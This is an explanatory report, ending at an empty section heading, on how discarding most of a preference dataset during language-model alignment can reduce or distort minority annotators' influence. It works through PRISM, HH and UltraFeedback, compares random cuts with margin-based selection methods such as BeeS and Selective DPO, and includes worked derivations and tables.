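# Whose preferences are lost when alignment datasets are cut to a small subset

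## What is preference data, who supplies it, and why is most of it sometimes thrown away?

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt someone judged to be better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these records late in training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to imitate example answers. Developers then adjust it toward the answers that people prefer, usually calling this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage is practical because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

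Several recent methods discard most of a preference dataset before training, because a well-chosen fraction may work as well as the whole. But people disagree about what makes an answer good, so discarding data may change the mix of opinions as well as reduce their number. The most exposed groups are those already small in the full dataset, such as annotators from a minority religion, speakers of a rare language, or prompts about an unusual kind of harm. Few researchers have measured this loss directly on preference data, so much of the case for it rests on derivation and on evidence from other kinds of data.

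### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). An annotator, a person who judges model answers for a dataset, asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered Jacob Zuma. Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Few people would dispute that choice, because the question has a factual answer. PRISM also contains conversations about abortion and the existence of God, where no such answer is available.

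Training needs a rule that connects choices like this one to numbers. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

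When the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 raises it to about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 to about 88 per cent. The margin of a recorded pair is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A negative margin means the answer the annotator rejected got the higher score.

A reward model supplies the scores. Developers usually build one by taking a trained language model and replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula above. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

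Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities to score answers. An answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives the answer to the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the reference. Training minimises −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))), averaged over all pairs, where m is the margin computed from these implied scores.

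Both methods assume one score function for everybody. Liu and colleagues point out that the basic formula has no term for who the annotator is, although annotators differ in values, expertise and attention. When two annotators disagree about the same pair of answers, training therefore treats the disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

### Who supplies the labels

The labels in some datasets come from people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early and widely used example, Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they instead tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer.

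The pool of annotators was narrow. Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork, and while they were vetting workers, roughly 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the data. A comparison by Kirk and colleagues lists 28 HH annotators with known demographics, and its percentages for Black and for Hispanic annotators correspond to one person each. In a pool like this, a single person may represent a whole group, and nobody can separate that person's habits from the group's views.

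In UltraFeedback, by contrast, GPT-4 judged the answers instead of people. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to grade the 255,864 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The grades yield 340,025 preference pairs. They match human opinion to a degree. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone agreed with the human choice in about 67 per cent of cases, averaged over four datasets with human labels.

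UltraFeedback has no human annotators, so cutting it can thin out groups of prompts, such as those in a rare language, but cannot remove a group of annotators. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports experiments on 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts and on 5,240 examples with human labels. Its UltraFeedback results therefore give no direct information about whose opinions a selection method keeps.

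### PRISM, a dataset that records who its annotators are

Identifying whose preferences a cut removes requires knowing who the annotators were, and developers rarely publish this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis according to which the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. PRISM is the main exception, and the rest of this report uses it as the running example.

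Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran 33 recruitment studies. The US and UK studies used samples that Prolific matches to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they divided the participant slots among regions so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out the others. Participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

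Every participant filled in a survey about their background and values, and 1,396 of them then talked with language models from a pool of 21. Each person was asked to have six conversations: two on any subject, two related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn for the participant to rate. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

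In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) converted ratings into preference pairs by taking every two answers from the same turn with different ratings and marking the higher-rated one as preferred. This gave 57,750 pairs from 1,394 annotators, an average of about 41 each. The pairs don't record how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, so a rating of 51 against 50 counts the same as 95 against 5.

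PRISM's sample is skewed despite efforts to make it broad. About 65 per cent of participants described themselves as White, and 59 per cent had a university degree. About 63 per cent were born in the US, the UK or elsewhere in Europe, compared with 4 per cent in Asia. Participants had to be fluent in English, and almost 99 per cent of the text is in English, so speakers of other languages are nearly absent. Some regional labels mostly or entirely represent one country. Every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94 per cent of the "Middle East" participants came from Israel. Thirty-one people gave their religion as Muslim, and eight gave their ethnicity as Indigenous. At the average rate of 41 pairs per person, eight people would supply around 330 of the 57,750 pairs. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to study what happens to some small groups, but others have too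 few participants.

### Why teams cut

One reason to discard preference data is that training on less of it takes less computation. DPO needs the probability of both answers in every pair, under both the model being trained and the reference copy, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. One pass over a tenth of the data takes about a tenth of the computation. Teams get this saving each time they train another model or try another setting.

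Cui and colleagues say that money, time and annotators' knowledge limit how much human feedback can be collected. Payments to PRISM participants came to roughly £14,850, or about 26 pence per preference pair, excluding any spending on software, staff or ethics review. Cutting a dataset saves this money only if the cut comes before labelling, when a team decides which comparisons to send to annotators. But an early cut also leaves no record of what small groups would have preferred in the skipped comparisons, whereas labels that were collected but not used can still be checked.

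Teams also cut data to remove noise, which arises when annotators misread instructions, click the wrong button or hurry. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the HH data had already been filtered before Anthropic released them. They also found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Such low agreement can make a cleaner subset attractive, but it does not show how much of the disagreement is error. Xu and colleagues report an analysis of two other preference datasets in which more than 30 per cent of examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that holds more widely, a filter aimed at noise will often remove sincere differences of opinion.

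Teams also differ in how they cut the data. Random subsampling keeps a random fraction of the examples, while data selection ranks them by a computed score, often the margin, and keeps the top-ranked ones.

### Three ways to lose a preference

The subset may contain none of a group's pairs. The training data then includes no direct evidence of what the group's members prefer, and the model can only extrapolate from everyone else's pairs.

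A group can also keep some of its pairs but make up a smaller share of the data than before. The retention ratio measures this change by dividing the group's share of the subset by its share of the full dataset. Suppose a small group supplied 1,800 of a dataset's 60,000 pairs, or 3 per cent. If a team keeps 6,000 pairs and 90 of them come from the group, the group's share falls to 1.5 per cent and its retention ratio is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Comparing survival rates gives the same figure, because 5 per cent of the group's pairs survived, against 10 per cent of all pairs. If 180 of the group's pairs had survived, the ratio would have been 1, but the group would still have lost nine tenths of its examples. The ratio measures only relative treatment, so it should be reported with the raw count.

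It also matters whether one counts people or pairs, because a few annotators can supply most of a dataset, as they did for HH. In a real example counted in people, Sana and colleagues drew a panel of 145 annotators from PRISM by a lottery with quotas matched to the US adult population. Annotators recruited in the US made up 39 per cent of the panel (56 of 145), compared with 26 per cent of PRISM as a whole, so their retention ratio was about 1.5 and everyone else's was about 0.83. This shift was deliberate, but in any subset, when one group's ratio is above 1, some other group's must be below 1.

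Finally, a group's preferences can have little effect on the trained model even when its pairs are kept, because the majority outvotes the group. Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, and 80 per cent prefer A while 20 per cent prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margin that best fits these votes is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. To fit the votes exactly, a model trained with DPO must multiply the reference copy's odds of A over B by 4^(1/β). With β = 1 that factor is 4, and a model that began with no leaning between the two would reproduce the 80–20 split. With β = 0.1, the value that Sana and colleagues used, the factor is 4^10, or about a million, so the same model would almost never produce B rather than A, even though the data included all the minority's votes. These figures are derived, not measured, and real training runs usually stop short of an exact fit.

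If selection halves the minority's share in this example from 20 to 10 per cent, the model with β = 1 will give B half as often. The model with β = 0.1 had already stopped giving B, so the cut changes almost nothing. A majority can outvote a minority only where both judge similar prompts. Where a small group asks about things that nobody else asks about, few other pairs contradict its surviving ones, and the danger is that too few survive. Both situations occur in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues found that identity had some influence on what people asked, but that most clusters of near-identical prompts drew people of varied backgrounds. One cluster on whether God exists had seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Preferences still differed when the prompts matched. In a separate sampling experiment, they found that a good average rating can hide a loss for a minority.

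### What it would mean to keep them

Pluralistic alignment aims to train models that serve or represent people with different values, not only their average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective on request, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

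Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training works against the distributional form, so they compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys before and after training. In most cases, the answers were further from the human distribution after training. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical. The comparison did not involve cutting the data, so the result concerns alignment training in general, and any effect of a cut would be additional.

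The three forms of pluralism require different things of a subset. Overton pluralism requires that a minority view remain present, but its exact share matters less. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way of training a single small model to produce several perspectives at once. A steerable model needs enough examples from each group to learn what that group prefers, so the raw count matters most. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that need only a little data from each group, but they still need some. Only the distributional form depends directly on shares, and a retention ratio of 1 is the right target for it only if the full dataset matched the population. PRISM does not match the world population, since only 4 per cent of its participants were born in Asia.

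## Does a purely random cut make small groups disappear?

Random subsampling does not favour any opinion, so every group's expected retention ratio is 1. If a team keeps a tenth of its data, each group loses about nine tenths of its pairs on average, but the exact loss varies from draw to draw. For a small group, how much it varies depends largely on whether the team draws pairs or people.

### Drawing pairs and drawing annotators

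The results below are calculated from PRISM's size, not measured. PRISM has 57,750 pairs from 1,394 annotators. A group of 14 annotators, or 1 per cent, would hold about 580 of those pairs if each member supplied the average of about 41.

Suppose a team draws 10 per cent of the pairs. About 58 of the group's pairs survive, and in 95 draws out of 100 the number falls between 44 and 72, a retention ratio of about 0.76 to 1.24. The chance of losing the whole group is negligible. Any given person has a 0.9^41, or 1.3 per cent, chance of losing all 41 pairs, so the 58 pairs come from nearly all of the 14 people, at about four each.

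If the team instead draws 10 per cent of the annotators, 139 people, and keeps everything they supplied, the subset is about the same size and the group's expected number of pairs is still 58. But each person's 41 pairs are now kept or dropped together. The draw misses all 14 people in the group about 23 per cent of the time, keeps one of them 36 per cent of the time, two 26 per cent of the time, and three or more 16 per cent of the time. Counted in people, the group's retention ratio is therefore 0, 0.7, 1.4 or higher. The ratio averages 1 over many draws, although no single draw can produce that value.

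The gap between drawing pairs and drawing annotators widens with deeper cuts. A 1 per cent draw of pairs keeps about six of the group's pairs, from about five people, and removes the group entirely about 0.3 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent draw of annotators keeps only 14 people from the whole dataset and misses the group about 87 per cent of the time.

The chance of missing every member of a group is roughly (1 − f)^g, where f is the fraction of annotators kept and g is the number of annotators in the group. A group needs about 29 members to keep that chance below 5 per cent in a 10 per cent draw. In a 1 per cent draw it needs about 270, nearly a fifth of the dataset. If all eight of PRISM's Indigenous participants supplied pairs, a 10 per cent draw of annotators would miss all of them 43 per cent of the time. It would miss all 31 Muslim participants about 4 per cent of the time.

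Teams make both kinds of cut. Taking random rows from a finished file draws pairs. Relying on a few people who each do a lot of the work, as happened with the HH dataset, is closer to drawing annotators. The lottery panel that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM also kept all the pairs from each chosen annotator. It supplied 5,737 pairs, just under 10 per cent of the dataset, but its quotas ensured that every group with a quota was included. Survey designers also oversample small groups, drawing them at a higher rate than everyone else.

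The same arithmetic applies to groups of prompts. UltraFeedback has about five pairs per prompt. If 20 of its prompts concern a rare kind of harm, a random sample of 10 per cent of prompts would miss all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, while a random sample of 10 per cent of individual pairs would almost never miss them all.

### Repeated judgements by one person

Both 10 per cent draws leave the group 58 pairs on average, but the two sets of 58 are not equally informative. Someone who likes long answers will tend to keep choosing them, so their 41st judgement adds less information about the group than a first judgement from somebody new.

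Survey statisticians express this loss as the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for clusters of equal size, and notes that the average size is a reasonable substitute when sizes differ:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of variation in judgements that comes from differences between people. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, because one person's judgements are then no more alike than judgements from different people. If ρ is 1, each person always judges the same way, so 41 judgements from one person give no more information than one. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent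 judgements that would give an equally precise estimate.

If ρ is 0.05, then before any cut m is about 41.4, the design effect is about 3.02, and the group's 580 pairs are equivalent to about 192 independent judgements. After a draw of pairs, m falls to about 4.1 and the design effect to about 1.16, so the remaining 58 pairs are equivalent to about 50 independent judgements. After a draw of annotators, m is still about 41.4, so 58 pairs are equivalent to only about 19, averaged over draws. A draw that keeps one of the group's annotators leaves the equivalent of about 14 independent judgements, and a draw that keeps two leaves about 27.

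| | Pairs from the group | People | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 580 | 14 | 192 | 74 |
| 10% of pairs | 58 | nearly 14 | 50 | 38 |
| 10% of annotators (average) | 58 | 1.4 | 19 | 7 |

Drawing pairs reduces a group's effective sample size less than drawing people does, because much of what it removes is repeated information from the same people. However many pairs one person judges, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent judgements, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. Dropping nine tenths of the pairs reduces the group's effective sample size by about three quarters, compared with nine tenths when the same share of people is dropped.

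The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but a follow-up to PRISM provides a check. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants after two years and asked each to compare four models in four conversations. One model's instructions included a description of the participant. For whether people picked that model, ρ was 0.06 when they judged the opening answers and 0.17 when they named a favourite after a longer conversation. Both values come from a logistic scale, which gives higher correlations than the yes-or-no choices themselves, so 0.05 looks reasonable. For ratings on a 0–100 slider, ρ was 0.23, but part of that reflects how generously each person rates, which cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

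These values describe the appeal of one model. People may be far more consistent on a subject such as religion, which would make ρ higher. The formula also ignores overlap among PRISM's pairs. Four rated answers to one prompt yield six pairs, but if an annotator rated A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing new. The full dataset therefore probably holds less information about the group than 192 independent judgements would, and sampling pairs removes some of the overlap.

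Preferences can differ widely even among similar people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students judged the same 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7 per cent of pairs, and another in 80 per cent. In 12 of 18 statistical fits, judgements varied more between annotators than between story pairs. If a random cut kept only one of the seven students, either of these preferences could be taken as the whole group's.

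### How much 192, 50 or 19 judgements can reveal

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many independent judgements it takes to detect a preference between two models nine times out of ten. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, and included only pairs of models with at least 200 judgements. For the median pair, people split about 82 to 18, which takes 26 judgements to detect. A quarter of the pairs were closer than 69 to 31, a split that takes 73 to detect. For the closest tenth, people split 58 to 42 or more evenly, which takes at least 395.

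Lee's approximation can also be used to calculate how lopsided a group's opinion must be before its data reveal it. With 192 effective judgements, a split of about 62 to 38 is enough. With 50 it has to be about 73 to 27, and with 19 about 87 to 13. So after a draw of annotators, only near-unanimity within the group would show up reliably. These figures apply to detecting a single average leaning. A reward model also learns from other people's pairs, so it may predict the group's choices better than the figures suggest where the group agrees with the majority, but not where it disagrees.

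Keeping all 14 people protects against the quirks of individuals, but not against anything they have in common besides their group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the design effect to different annotators who share an employer, a schedule or distressing material. In their illustration, 1,000 workers in clusters of 200, with one judgement each and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent workers. They point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation between annotators. They also show that if shared conditions bias judgements in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias. A random cut would not remove it either, because it preserves the expected mix of judgements.

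### What happened when PRISM's panels chose a model

The figures so far measure how much evidence remains after a cut. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues tested how people fare when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They say the ideal experiment would train a separate model on each panel's feedback. Instead, they had each panel pick its favourite from the 21 existing models, then measured how well that model suited other participants.

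Four kinds of panel were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from PRISM's census-matched US sample. These resemble a random cut of annotators. Three more kinds had 100 members each, who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues drew many panels of each kind and recorded the outcome for the whole US sample, for participants who were not men, for non-white participants and for those under 45.

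Kirk and colleagues used two measures of welfare, meaning how well a model suits people. One was the average rating of the model's opening answers, and the other was how often people rated the model highest when it was among those they saw. A panel chose its model by the same measure the researchers then used to judge the result.

Smaller random panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people less well. For almost any level of welfare, a larger panel was at least as likely to pick a model that reached it. Excluding people from the panel tended to hurt them. All-male panels, for example, picked worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative panels of the same size did.

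The all-white panels appeared to do better than representative panels of 100 when judged by the average for the whole US sample, but non-white participants were worse off.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70 per cent of a population is white, and white people rate model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while everyone else rates X at 50 and Y at 58. The overall averages are 64.0 for X and 63.6 for Y. An all-white panel will nearly always choose X. A representative panel will often choose Y by chance, because the overall averages are so close. Choosing Y lowers the overall average by 0.4 points and raises the minority's rating by 8. Kirk and colleagues do not establish that this happened in PRISM, but the example shows why a team that checks its subset only against an average could prefer the subset that serves a minority worse. Researchers who prune image datasets track worst-group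 accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it serves least well, for the same reason.

No panel could have satisfied everybody. Even the model US participants chose most often was their top choice in only 45 per cent of the conversations where it appeared, though each conversation included at most three other models.

The results were similar in the UK sample, and when Kirk and colleagues filled in estimated ratings for models that a participant had never seen. They warn that the samples are too small to be representative on traits they did not measure. The experiment also cannot separate differences in taste from differences in what people talked about, since a panel may choose a model that is good at its favourite subjects. The result may not carry over to training, because a panel choosing among finished models has to take one and reject 20, whereas training on the panel's pairs could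 produce a model that combines several tastes.

### Rankings from 100 people

When Kirk and colleagues ranked models by preference using random samples of 100 people, which model came first depended heavily on who was in the sample, because the top ten had fairly similar scores. They first ranked the models with 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation, then repeated the ranking for 1,000 random samples of 100. Their method simulates moving from model to model, switching to a randomly chosen rival as often as that rival wins their direct comparisons. A model's score is the share of time the simulation spends on it.

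A sample of 100 participants supplied about 2,835 comparisons. Spread across the 210 possible pairs of 21 models, that is about 14 per pair, compared with 168 for the full set of participants. Lee estimates that 14 is too few to detect even the median difference on Chatbot Arena, although the ranking method gains some precision by combining evidence across pairs. Samples of ten people gave about one comparison per pair, and almost any model could rank highly. A 10 per cent draw of PRISM's annotators contains 139 people, not many more than 100, so two teams that each drew a random 10 per cent could easily end up with different top-ranked models.

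This noise also complicates comparisons between groups. Kirk and colleagues found that llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, while mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance could account for part of both shifts. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which covers newer models, reports average shifts of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. These averages are not directly comparable with the PRISM figures, which are the largest shifts. A random 10 per cent of PRISM's participants would include about six people born in Asia, and even with a sample of ten, almost any model could rank near the top.

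## How do selection scores decide whose preferences stay?

Unlike a random cut, data selection depends on what each pair contains. Most published methods score pairs by the margin or something close to it. The sign of the margin shows whether the scoring model ranks the two responses in the same order as the annotator, so selecting by margin partly determines which annotators' choices count, even when a method's designers only meant to remove noise.

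### Keeping large margins

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes BeeS, which combines two margins to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. The external margin comes from a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The implicit margin comes from the implied scores of a small language model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.

BeeS converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1 along a straight line. A margin of −2 or lower becomes 0, and an upper limit chosen from the data becomes 1. If the two numbers are p and q, the combined score is:

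pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Two values of 0.9 give a score of 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. If one value is 0, the score is 0 unless the other is exactly 1, so a 0 from either model in effect excludes a pair. Deng and colleagues keep the highest-scoring pairs and require that pairs with negative margins be excluded.

The BeeS subset contains 6,000 preference pairs, about 10 per cent of UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses a GPT-4 model to compare a model's answers to 805 questions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, Llama-3-8B won 19.5 per cent of comparisons when trained on the BeeS subset, 17.3 per cent when trained on the full dataset, and 12.3 per cent when trained on a random 10 per cent of it.

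Deng and colleagues also justify preferring large margins mathematically. They assume that all the labels came from one true reward function plus random error. The error pulls the trained model's parameters toward zero, and choosing large margins counteracts this. Under this assumption, an annotator with different values can only appear as a source of error.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar rule in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, arguing that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to score the half it has not seen. It repeats this three times and averages each pair's scores. The score is the DPO loss, which falls as the margin rises, so the "easiest" pairs have the largest margins. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy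 to hard, raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent.

To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of a smaller dataset. Training on those pairs still did harm. They concluded that the pairs exceed the model's capacity, and found some support for this when they compared model sizes. The best share of the data to use rose from 64 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent for one with 14 billion. But reversing the labels would also fail to remove the harm if sensible people disagree about these pairs, because neither label would suit everyone, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

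In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by using an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. Training on easier pairs worked consistently better than training on harder ones, especially for smaller models. The easiest 20 per cent often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute, and easy pairs kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy. But an oracle gives each answer one true score, so the design cannot represent two groups who want opposite answers and are both right about what they want.

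### Keeping small or middling margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the other end of the ranking, the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They reason that DPO scales each pair's effect on the model by 1 / (1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This weight is one half when the margin is zero and close to zero when the margin is large and positive, so the model learns little from pairs it already gets right by a large margin.

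Qi and colleagues specify in a footnote that "smallest" refers to the margin's numerical value, not its absolute value, so −3 comes before −1, which comes before 0.1. This distinction matters a great deal for a minority. The ranking fits awkwardly with their own argument, which assumes margins of zero or more and describes negative ones as undesirable. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, the selected subset contains only pairs with negative margins.

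On SHP, a human-labelled dataset of 385,000 pairs, a reward model trained on the selected tenth still averaged 70.6 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 70.1 per cent for the full dataset and 68.8 per cent for a random tenth. RewardBench tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher.

LossDiff-IRM discards the preference pairs with the highest and lowest scores. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first estimated each pair's influence, or how much training on it would help the model on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and trained on each third. Training on the lowest third made the model worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and training on the highest third led it to overfit a narrow set of pairs. Only the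 middle third brought steady improvement.

Exact influence takes hours to compute even for small models, so LossDiff-IRM uses two scores that are faster to compute. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the model in training and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The method keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores, which made up 50 to 64 per cent of the data. On AlpacaEval's questions, Llama-3.1-8B trained on these pairs beat the version from before preference training in 87 per cent of comparisons, compared with 78 per cent when trained on all the data and 61 per cent when trained on only the dropped pairs.

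The validation set determines whether a training pair's influence counts as helpful. A group that makes up a fifth of the validation set is outnumbered there, as it is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also found that the overlap between selections varied with the target model, so a group could keep its pairs in one model's subset and lose them in another's.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* selects data without using the labels. It scores every answer to each prompt, drops the third of prompts whose answers vary most in score, and keeps the higher-scoring half of the rest. The remaining 33 per cent of the data consists of prompts with several good answers and no obvious winner. For Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 17.5 per cent with all the data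 to 25.2 per cent with the subset. With DPO, it fell from 18.2 to 17.7 per cent.

The same paper also uses the scores to flag possible labelling mistakes, where labels and scores match poorly. That use does depend on what the annotator chose, and a sincere minority choice would look the same as a mistake.

### Why the studies disagree about difficulty

The results conflict most directly on negative margins. Deng and colleagues trained models on 2,000 HH pairs from different parts of the implicit-margin ranking and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Models trained on the most positive margins had a win rate of 92 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for margins near zero and 32 per cent for the most negative. Yet a reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on the lowest tenth of HH averaged 70.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 68.0 per cent for a random tenth.

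The scoring models are one possible explanation. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin marks a pair that goes against the dataset's general tendency. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already gone through preference training, so a negative margin may mark something the model had not learned. The two teams also measured different outcomes, a reward model's accuracy and a chatbot's win rate, which need not rise and fall together. These explanations are conjecture, because the studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

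Which pairs count as easy also depends on which model scores them. Deng and colleagues found that external and implicit margins were only weakly related on UltraFeedback, and that some pairs with strongly positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, also report that the two margins often give contradictory ratings of the same data. They subtract the implicit margin from the external one, which favours pairs where a reward model scores one response clearly higher but the model in training does not yet.

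Zhang, Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of BeeS in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. They argue that a model learns little from a pair with a large score gap if it has already learned that pair. Their method, DOTA, favours the pairs that the current model gets most wrong. But a reward model supplies the labels, so "wrong" means that the current model disagrees with the reward model. Selecting difficult pairs helps a dissenting annotator only if that annotator's label makes the pair difficult.

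### An 80–20 disagreement under each rule

A small example shows what these rules do to a minority. The figures are derived, not measured. Suppose many annotators each judge the same two answers once. For 80 per cent of them, the hidden score of A is 1 higher than that of B, and for the other 20 per cent it is 1 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people sometimes choose against their own leaning, so 73.1 per cent of the majority's choices go to A, as do 26.9 per cent of the minority's. The overall share for A is:

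0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

If a scoring model has no information about who is judging, it fits these choices best when it scores A above B by log(0.639 / 0.361), or 0.57. Every recorded choice of A then has a margin of +0.57, and every choice of B has a margin of −0.57.

Dropping the negative margins removes every choice of B. The minority's share of the remaining pairs is 0.2 × 0.269 / 0.639, or 8.4 per cent, a retention ratio of 0.42. Even this ratio overstates how much of the minority's view survives. The minority's only remaining pairs are those in which its members picked A, the answer they usually like less, so the subset doesn't represent their view.

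The minority loses more of its share when the two groups disagree more strongly. Its share falls to 13.2 per cent if each group favours its answer by 0.5 instead of 1, and to 3.3 per cent if each favours its answer by 2.

About 60 per cent of the discarded pairs would come from majority annotators who chose against their own leaning, which is the kind of noise the filter is meant to remove. The other 40 per cent would be the minority's sincere choices. Without information about the annotators, nobody could tell the two kinds of pair apart, so the discarded pairs would not look suspicious.

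*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives some idea of how often people agree with labels that a reward model rejects. Its procedure keeps pairs whose labels match its reward models' preferences and reverses the labels of the rest. When two baseline reward models were tested as the filter, people agreed with 57 per cent of the reversed labels for one and 61 per cent for the other. If the checkers had to choose one answer or the other, they sided with the original annotator in roughly four cases out of ten.

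The table applies each kind of rule to the 80–20 example, with ties broken at random.

| Rule | Minority's share of the subset | Share of pairs that favour B |
|---|---|---|
| No cut, or a random cut | 20% | 36% |
| Drop negative margins, or keep the easiest half | 8.4% | 0% |
| Reverse the labels of pairs with negative margins | 20% | 0% |
| Keep the lowest 10%, counting sign | 40% | 100% |
| Keep the middle 60% | 17% | 27% |
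| Select prompts without using labels | 20% | 36% |

Reversing labels gives a retention ratio of exactly 1 but records every minority annotator as preferring A. Counting the surviving pairs would not reveal this.

Keeping the lowest margins doubles the minority's share, but only by discarding every choice of A. A model trained on that subset would learn to give the answer that 80 per cent of people like less, so the subset does not represent the population or its balance of opinion. Keeping the middle of the range does less damage, but it still removes a larger share of the B choices than of the A choices, because both lose the same number of pairs and there are fewer B choices to start with.

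### Prompts on which everyone agrees

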